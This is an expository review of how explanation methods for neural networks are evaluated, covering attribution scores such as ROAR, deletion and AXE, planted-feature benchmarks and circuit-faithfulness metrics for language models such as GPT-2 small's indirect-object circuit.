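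A heat map can also score well on ROAR without containing any information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two-pixel images in which the first pixel alone determines the label. A rule that marks the first pixel for every network gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel leaves no information about the label.

Their experiments show that the shape of the removed region strongly affects accuracy after retraining. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 62 per cent accuracy when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, but only 5 per cent when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice used any information about the original network. Song and colleagues then blurred finished heat maps, which makes the removed regions more compact but cannot add information about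 the network. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest values to their neighbours improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions, had the same bias.

Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Some of these two methods' large advantage in the original results may come from the shape of their maps, although the blurring experiments do not show how much.

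### Scores that disagree

If several scores all measured faithfulness, they should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order and rank meaningless maps last. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, tested both expectations by applying 14 scores, six of them meant to measure faithfulness, to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods. The dummies were random values, an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with two networks, and 2,000 small images from CIFAR-10.

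They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. No two faithfulness scores were significantly correlated on every network and dataset. One score checks whether adding important pixels steadily raises the output. With white as the replacement colour, its correlation with deletion was −0.67, so the two scores ranked the methods in mostly opposite orders. With another replacement, the correlation was −0.01. Deletion's own rankings also varied with the replacement, and the correlation between them sometimes fell below 0.2.

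No faithfulness score consistently gave all three dummy methods a poor rank. On one of the network architectures, deletion ranked random values well, and so did a version that removes square patches. The patch version's rankings barely changed with the replacement colour (the correlations were above 0.85), so stability doesn't guarantee that a score is sound. The score based on steady increases ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

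Scores can also rank methods differently from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) ranks the methods separately for each image and uses Krippendorff's α to measure how well the rankings agree. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any of the removal-based scores was 0.48. A method that scores best on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image.

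Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got higher agreement between images with a test that removes nothing. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two of them from the class being explained, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on those two. For one network, α reached 0.71 on ImageNet as a whole and 0.88 on grids of cats and sports cars, but for a smaller network it stayed below 0.6. They also calculated several scores from the same grids, and these usually ranked the methods differently. They note that a method could get perfect scores by highlighting a single pixel, which would tell the user almost nothing. Agreement between images is necessary for a good score but does not show that the score measures faithfulness.

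### What an attribution cannot tell its user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot reliably answer questions about how the output f(x) would change if one feature moved within some distance δ of its present value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would improve their chances, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

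The family has two defining properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output on a set of comparison inputs called the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Many people regard these properties as reasons to trust a method.

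The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

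Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.6, the same as at the baseline income. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the score could rise, fall or stay flat as income increases around the applicant's current level, as long as it is 0.6 at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to models with other features. For any attribution value and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

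The theorem expresses this as a limit on any rule for answering yes or no from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity the chance of correctly answering no, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. Raising a feature with a positive attribution therefore may not raise the output, and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it.

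This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

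The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear, to methods that are not both complete and linear, or to users who know enough about the model to rule out the problematic cases. The gradient is still reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not show that SHAP computes Shapley values incorrectly. The A-or-B model's Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if A were missing.

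Users can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5 per cent change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and someone has to suspect the watermark first. Zhou and colleagues note that developers use attribution methods because they cannot anticipate every such flaw in their data. To test whether the methods would expose such a flaw, researchers have to plant one themselves.

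## How do attribution methods fare when the right answer is known?

Zhou and colleagues designed their watermark test, in which they reassign the labels before planting the watermark, to fix a weakness in earlier benchmarks. In one, the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird, so the benchmark's makers concluded that a correct heat map should highlight only the background. But a network trained on those images was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together, so nobody could tell which it relied on. Cutting out the animal doesn't isolate the background either, because the outline of the hole can still reveal which animal was there.

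### How accuracy limits what a network can ignore

Reassigning the labels solves this by weakening every clue except the watermark. If each image keeps its label with probability r, a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r). When a network's accuracy exceeds p*, researchers compute its heat maps and measure how much of the attribution falls where the watermark can appear.

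A short calculation shows how much a higher accuracy rules out. Suppose the network ignores the watermark on a fraction q of the images, selected by their original content. On those images its expected accuracy is at most p*, and on the rest it is at most 1. Its overall accuracy p must then satisfy

p ≤ (1 − q) + q·p*, which gives q ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − p*).

With r = 0.5 and an accuracy of 95 per cent, q is at most 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent of the images. With r = 0.8 and the same accuracy, q can be as high as 25 per cent. If the labels stay as they were (r = 1), p* is 1 and accuracy sets no limit on q, which is why the dog-and-bird benchmark failed.

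A network might also beat p* by luck. If it ignores the watermark, its chance of getting at least m of N test images right is at most the sum, over n from m to N, of the binomial probabilities C(N, n)·(p*)ⁿ·(1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. With p* = 0.5, this bound is about 1 per cent for nine or more correct answers out of ten. It is less than 1 in 10⁴³ for 190 or more out of 200, the size of the test set for each pair of classes in the experiments below.

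The guarantee covers a region of the image, not particular pixels. A network can classify an image as negative because it has no watermark in the usual place, so a correct map may highlight that place. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the region as the whole area that any of the changes could affect, in images of both classes.

### Birds and beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME on photographs of bird species that networks often confuse. LIME hides different regions of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, using one of five planted features: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of random pixels.

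Seventy of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. The maps usually showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead someone about why a network made a negative prediction. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it relied more on the planted feature, but only SHAP's maps of the watermark showed a steady increase in attribution.

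When r is above 0.5, the network can also use the bird, and the right share for each is less clear. Shapley values give one answer if we treat the altered region and the rest of the image as two players that together raise accuracy, from 0.5 to 1 for a nearly perfect network. The rest of the image adds at most r − 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its average contribution is therefore at most (r − 0.5)/2, which is a share of at most r − 0.5 of the total gain of 0.5. The planted feature should then get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70 per cent when r = 0.8. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other planted features did not follow this pattern.

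The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues labelled beer reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their network reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could only do by using these articles. Its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review, are often used as explanations. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

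Rationale models, which first select words and then classify the review from those words alone, usually selected the right articles. They did worse when half of each review contained articles unrelated to its label, sometimes selecting those articles and missing useful ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which researchers insert words that give away the label, confirm that the model uses them, and check whether attribution methods rank them near the top.

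### Rules that combine several objects

A single watermark that decides the label is about the simplest thing a network could rely on. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tried harder cases in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. They used small black images that contain an A, a B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They labelled the images by seven different rules and trained a network for each rule.

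Under one of the two simple rules, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. Under one of the five complex rules, if the small box is present, the label depends on whether the large box is also present. Otherwise, the label depends on whether the letter is A or B.

Kim and colleagues checked that each network had learned its rule by testing it on new images of every combination, including images that differed by a single object. This establishes which objects the network relies on, but not how its weights carry out the rule. Researchers can specify that only by building networks with known circuits. Kim and colleagues then tested ten leading attribution methods, and counted a map as a success if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects.

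Most methods passed on average for the simple rules, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Even the better maps got worse as the images contained more objects, because some of the attribution went to irrelevant ones. With the complex rules, only one method succeeded on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects, and only for one rule. It was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. Integrated gradients was among the best methods in the study, but it highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so someone who saw only its maps could not have worked out which rule a network was following.

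### Cutting off part of the image

Researchers can also guarantee that part of an image cannot affect a given output. In the grid test that Fresz and colleagues used, a map scores well if it highlights the photographs of the right class, but the network processes the whole grid. It may find evidence for one breed of dog in a photograph of another breed, in which case a map that highlights both is correct. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) rules this out with a test called DiFull, which passes each of the four photographs through the network's convolutional layers separately and connects each output to only one of them, so the other three cannot affect it. The test also places two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

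Grad-CAM highlighted both of these photographs, although one could not have influenced the output. It averages the gradient over the whole image to get a single weight for each internal feature, which discards information about where the influence came from. RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside their deletion score, covers random parts of the image and assigns importance to whatever was visible when the output was high. RISE also assigned importance to disconnected photographs.

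The plain gradient and integrated gradients scored nearly perfectly on DiFull, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. On an ordinary grid with the connections intact, their attributions at the input layer fell outside the target photograph nearly as often as inside it. DiFull can therefore show that a method credits pixels that could not have affected the output, but a perfect score is little evidence of how well the method ranks the pixels that could have. LRP did well on both tests, although Rao and colleagues found that its results on ordinary grids depended heavily on its settings.

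### Birds with removable parts

To measure how much each part of an image matters, researchers have to remove parts without producing the strange images that undermine deletion scores. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in 2023 with *FunnyBirds*, a set of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, for example, and fill in whatever was behind it. The training set also includes birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to treat all of those species as correct.

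The beak's importance is then the drop in the network's output for that species when the beak disappears. Hesse and colleagues compared these measured importances with the explanations for 24 combinations of network and method. Most methods found the important areas fairly well, but all had trouble showing which parts mattered more than others. The ranking of the methods also changed between network architectures.

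BagNet got the highest overall score, which combined this comparison with several other measures. Participants in the earlier bird studies could barely tell its maps apart, so an explanation can score well here and still be of little use to a person.

Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because removing one part at a time assumes that the network treats each part separately. If the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird, both look unimportant, as in the A-or-B model. With better pictures, we can trust the measured effect of each removal, but we still don't know how to divide credit between parts that can replace each other.

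### The same test on images, time series and tables

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) extends this approach. It defines the importance of part j as gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j), where f is the network's output. This is ground truth about the network rather than the data, so the definition works even for an inaccurate network.

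They reduced the FunnyBirds pictures to black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from its centre to each point along its outline. For tabular data, they trained a network on rows of three numbers whose label depends on a known formula. A number cannot be removed the way a beak can, so they lowered it by one hundredth of its range and measured the change in the output.

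The table below shows the average similarity between the explanations and the measured importances, where 1 is a perfect match. It covers the six methods applied to more than one kind of data. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
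| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no current method is reliably faithful across all three kinds of data. That seems right, but the table is a poor guide to which method is best. On silhouettes, the top three methods' scores varied so much between images (standard deviations of about 0.43) that the small gaps in the averages mean little. The ranking also depends on how researchers measure distance from the known answer. A different score, which measures whether important areas receive higher values than random locations, reversed the order. LIME came first with 0.93, and the plain gradient got 0.50, which is what a random map would get.

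The gradient does well on tabular data because it measures almost the same thing as this ground truth. Lowering an input number by a small step changes the output by roughly the size of the step times the gradient. Integrated gradients instead compares the input with a row of zeros. Its score of 0.64 shows that it is a poor guide to the effect of small changes, but doesn't measure how well it computes its own quantity.

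### Do results on planted features carry over?

A planted watermark may be easier to find than the subtle patterns in real data. If so, failing to find one should count against a method more than finding one counts in its favor. Kim and colleagues describe their scores as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice, and the scores fell further when they replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each planted feature was. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but users need the most help with flaws that are hard to see.

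Artificial features are not always easier than natural ones, though. A colour shift or a blurred border has no outline, so a method that divides images into objects may do better on natural features. The poor results on features without outlines matter most to someone looking for accidental flaws in a dataset, because those flaws often have no outline either.

The possibility that a network uses some other cue is a more serious problem for tests that don't change the labels. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't predict the shape, so highlighting it is clearly a mistake. But the test also treats the whole shape as the correct answer, and a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that plants features at known positions in time series,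 also records where the useful information is, but a network doesn't necessarily use that information.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images and checks whether attributions to real concepts shrink as the network comes to rely on the block. It estimates how much the network still relies on those concepts from its accuracy on images without the block. This accuracy is a reasonable indicator, but it lacks the guarantee that reassigning the labels provides.

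The drawback of that guarantee is that a network trained on random labels need not learn anything about birds. Nobody wants to use such a network, and a method that explains it well may still fail on one that combines hundreds of natural cues. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before examining the real model, developers plant features in their own data, train networks that must use them, and check that their chosen method finds them. Hesse and colleagues likewise want tests on natural images alongside their own. A method that fails the check with planted features is a bad choice for finding similar flaws, but passing it is only a minimum standard.

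### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject comparing explanations with an ideal one. They criticise the common practice of treating a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation of all its predictions. Their example is a model that outputs 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ plus a constant. Several popular scores check only the order and signs of the importances, so an explanation that ranks X₁ first would get the same score if the model's coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, even though X₂ barely matters in the first case and matters almost as much as X₁ in the second.

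Their follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), applies this objection to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. Comparing every model's explanation with the same ideal rewards explanations that hide these differences, which could include whether a model uses race.

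This is a strong argument against masks drawn by experts, or any other answer fixed without regard to the model. It is weaker against FunnyBirds, which measures importance separately for each network, and against label reassignment, where accuracy shows that the particular network used the planted feature. The example with coefficients partly depends on using a crude score, since a score that compared their sizes would distinguish the models.

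The alternative that Rawal and colleagues propose, called AXE, tests whether the features named in an explanation predict the model's output. It works on tabular data:

1. Take one row, such as a loan applicant, and the n features that its explanation ranks as most important.
2. Find the k rows in the dataset that are most similar on those n features, ignoring all the others.
3. Use the model's predictions for those k rows to guess its prediction for the applicant.
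4. Repeat this for every row, using that row's own explanation, and report the share of correct guesses.

In their example, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever X₁ is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) names X₁, the neighbours all have an output of 1, so the guess is right. If it names X₂, the neighbours' outputs are a mixture of ones and zeros, and the score is about 0.5. A score based on changing X₁ slightly and rerunning the model would not distinguish the two explanations, because X₁ stays positive and the output doesn't change.

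Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on models built to fool LIME and SHAP. These models base their decisions on race or sex when given realistic data, but use a harmless feature on the artificial data points that LIME and SHAP generate, so both methods rank the harmless feature as most important. In all ten cases, AXE scored the true explanation higher (0.96 to 1.00) than the false ones (0.68 to 0.77). Two scores based on changing the inputs failed, one in three cases and the other in seven. AXE needs no ground truth to run, but this test of it relied on the researchers knowing which feature each model used.

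### Two features that always agree

AXE measures how well the features named in an explanation predict a model's output, but a feature can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and all high-income applicants live in one district and all low-income applicants in another. An explanation that names the district gets a perfect AXE score, just like one that names income. But moving an applicant to the other district would not change the model's decision.

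AXE cannot detect this error because it never runs the model on a changed input. It uses only the rows, the model's predictions for them, and the explanations. A second model that used only the district would make the same predictions on these rows, so any explanation would get the same score for both models. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ. When two models make identical predictions for different reasons, AXE does not reveal the difference, and neither would a fixed ideal explanation. AXE would also have missed the deception in their tests if the harmless feature had tracked race perfectly.

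The only way to find out which feature the lender's model uses is to test it on inputs such as an applicant with a high income from the poorer district. The data contain no such applicant, and Rawal and colleagues hold that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect how we judge its explanations. Their principle therefore rules out the test needed here.

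## Do intervention scores pick out the circuit a network uses?

To test a claim about a circuit, researchers change values inside the network and check whether the behaviour continues without the components outside the circuit. They do this because changing the inputs can show which features a model depends on, but not which of its components produce the behaviour.

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and found a circuit for it by hand. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*). Each component can pass information to every later one, so there are about 32,000 connections, and the circuit contains a small fraction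 of them.

### Running a network with only its circuit intact

The test has three steps:

1. Run the full network on a prompt and measure the behaviour. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the number a network gives to a possible next word before it converts these numbers into probabilities.
2. Run the network again on the same prompt. Let the circuit's components compute as usual, but replace every signal from outside the circuit.
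3. Repeat this for many prompts and compare the outputs of the two runs.

The replacement can be zero, random noise, the component's average value over a set of prompts, or its value on one other prompt. The last option is called resampling. For IOI, the other prompt might be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has the same structure but different names.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters. Replacing a component's output with zeros deletes everything it contributed and can push the network far from its normal activations. Replacing it with an average or a resampled value deletes only the information that differs between prompts. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so these replacements preserve that information, and the circuit only has to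 select the right name. With zeros, the circuit must also determine that a name should come next.

Researchers can replace a component's whole output, which affects every component that receives it, or only the value sent along one connection, which affects a single recipient. They can also reverse the test by running the network on the prompt about Gary and Nora, restoring the circuit's original values, and checking whether the network outputs "Mary" again. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a different test, because the restored information can travel through connections outside the circuit.

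### The faithfulness score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the measure of the behaviour, M is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full network, 0.5 with everything replaced, and 3.3 for the circuit. The score is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

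A score of 1 means the circuit produces the same logit difference as the full network. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

A score of 0.8 means the circuit's components are enough to recover 80 per cent of the effect on the tested prompts, given the chosen replacements, but the intact network may not need them. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, either of which can produce the right answer alone, like the features in the A-or-B model. A circuit containing one pathway scores 1, but removing that pathway from the intact network doesn't change its answer.

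*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a measure called kill, which compares the effect of removing the circuit with the effect of removing everything. Kill is 0 for either pathway in this example. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly removes the circuit and applies the faithfulness formula to what remains. The result should be close to 0, but here it would be 1. Even so, a kill of 0 doesn't prove that the pathway was unused. The network may normally use that pathway and switch to the other only when the first is removed.

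These checks are especially important when a program searches for circuits by maximising the score. Khadka uses reinforcement learning to train a program that deletes connections from GPT-2 small, with a reward for small circuits that remain faithful. Since the program might exploit weaknesses in the score, Khadka also tests its circuits on seven behaviours not used in training. Removing the circuits destroyed the behaviours, and random sets with the same number of connections did not reproduce them. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the program found all the important components or all but one. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, although researchers had mostly identified the published components through interventions too.

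### How the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven published circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit. The original study had replaced components with their averages, treated each word position separately, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference. This percentage is m(C)/m(M), without subtracting m(∅).

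Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score, and the median was well above 100 per cent when the researchers also followed the circuit's word positions. This is worrying because the version with both changes best matches what the original study claimed about the circuit. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered the scores, as did making replacements at every word position. Some combinations gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that the original researchers would have been much less confident in their circuit if they had seen these scores, and might have chosen different connections.

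The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full network's. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 for the full network, and 2 and 2 for the circuit. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Dividing first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they divided first. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit could match the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

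*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several kinds of replacement. Readers can see where the results disagree, but someone still has to decide which replacement fits the claim.

### Networks with known circuits

When researchers know a network's mechanism, they can check whether a poor result is due to the circuit or to the test. Miller and colleagues used the Tracr network that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One connection runs directly from the input to the attention head that does the averaging. The head uses only the letters' positions from this connection, and these are the same whatever the letters are. The circuit can therefore leave out the connection if the test resamples its value from another input, but not if the test replaces the value with zeros, which removes the position information.

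An earlier study tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling, but judged them against the circuit needed when activations were set to zero. All three seemed to miss part of that circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared connection-based versions of the methods with the circuit needed under resampling, all three found it perfectly. The two studies agreed on how the compiled network worked, but differed on whether supplying the positions counted as part of the task.

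*InterpBench* creates known circuits in trained networks. Its method relies on swapping values between two inputs. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. A program computing 17 + 25 carries a 1 and returns 42. For 30 + 47, it carries a 0. If we run the program on 17 + 25 but replace the carried 1 with this 0, it returns 32. If certain activations in a network represent the carry, replacing them with their values for 30 + 47 should also change the network's answer for 17 + 25 to 32.

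*InterpBench* contains 85 networks trained to follow Tracr circuits and one trained to follow a simplified IOI circuit. Training continued until, on the validation data, every swap of values inside the circuit had the effect the known circuit predicted and every swap outside it left the output unchanged. Because the researchers trained the networks to respond to interventions this way, they can say which components produce the output. However, the networks are much smaller and simpler than current language models.

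Circuits that researchers find in ordinary networks look less tidy. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- *Equivalence:* on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship with that of the full network.
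- *Minimality:* removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection added at random.

Both Tracr circuits passed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than passed none. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits from trained models were still far from random, so a circuit can fail these strict tests and have some value. But the failures make it doubtful that these circuits can serve as ground truth for grading new search methods. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also argues that measuring overlap with a published circuit can't replace measuring faithfulness.

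### Two measures in the MIB benchmark

A circuit's score also depends on its size, because a larger circuit leaves less of the network to replace. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each search method rank the connections, then measure faithfulness for ten circuits that keep between 0.1 and 100 per cent of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the connections, their two measures are

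CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be an excellent 1.2, but its CMD would be 0.2 because the circuits score higher than the full network. CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining the network's whole computation, including the components that push towards a wrong answer.

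The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The best method on average was EAP-IG, a form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. This is much faster than replacing the connections one at a time. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. On IOI in Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, EAP-IG's CMD was 0.01, compared with 0.74 for randomly ranked connections.

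Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to follow a known IOI circuit to check the rankings directly. They measured the probability that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. Guessing would give about 0.5. A version of EAP-IG did best, with 0.81. The exact method, which actually replaces each connection in turn, scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02).

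This failure may have occurred partly because the exact method is slow and was run on only a small number of examples. Measuring one connection at a time can also miss connections that can replace each other, as in the A-or-B model.

Another comparison suggests that a good CMD can result from using the same kind of values in the search and the test. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a much better CMD when it used values from other prompts (0.03) than when it used averages (0.29). Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also used values from other prompts to compute CMD. On the network with the known circuit, averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73. A large advantage in CMD therefore need not carry over to finding known connections. The comparison doesn't show that averages are generally better, because the gap is small and the networks are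 different.

MIB also tests methods for locating a single variable, such as the carry, in a network's activations. Methods trained with knowledge of that variable did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A search method can return several circuits of the same size, and researchers usually choose the one with the highest faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that circuit is also the one that best reproduces the network's behaviour. The tests covered four tasks with published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten *InterpBench* networks.

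For each circuit S they computed two numbers. F(S) is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured by how closely its output probabilities match the full network's. Q(S) measures behaviour on 100 other prompts. For most tasks, it is the percentage of answers that match the full network's, including its mistakes; for Greater-Than, it is the percentage of completions that give a later year. Geng and colleagues say that faithfulness *misranks* two circuits B and W of equal size if

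Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The first circuits to be compared were made by swapping some of a known or published circuit's connections for others, keeping the size the same. On Greater-Than, with the same circuits and Q values, faithfulness misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs when it was computed with resampled replacement values and 53.4 per cent when it was computed with zeros. In the pairs misranked under zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q.

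Zeros sometimes worked better than averages. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its edited copies, faithfulness misranked 3.9 per cent of pairs using zeros and 33.9 per cent using averages. But some of the worst failures with zeros involved a known mechanism. On one *InterpBench* network, faithfulness using zeros misranked 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the true circuit and an edited copy, with an average loss of 61 points. With resampled values, it misranked 1.1 per cent.

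They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task, which produced 1,680 circuits. Besides edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which tests and removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table covers the four tasks with published circuits. It gives the percentage of pairs misranked, with the average loss in Q among those pairs in brackets.

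| Search method | Resampled values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8 points) | 23.1 (2.6 points) | 44.1 (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1 points) | 46.2 (1.5 points) | 37.6 (1.4 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9 points) | 25.2 (1.3 points) | 39.9 (1.4 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0 points) | 18.8 (4.3 points) | 42.9 (11.8 points) |

With resampled values, 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs were misranked, but the average loss was at most 2 points, so many of these circuits were nearly tied. On IOI, for example, Q comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so one answer changes it by a third of a point. Some of the misrankings may be due to chance, or to the difference between comparing probabilities and comparing answers.

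Geng and colleagues repeated the test using differences in logits and in probabilities, and found similar misranking rates. Agreement between formulas isn't a reliable safeguard, because all three favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on these tasks. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 of those cases.

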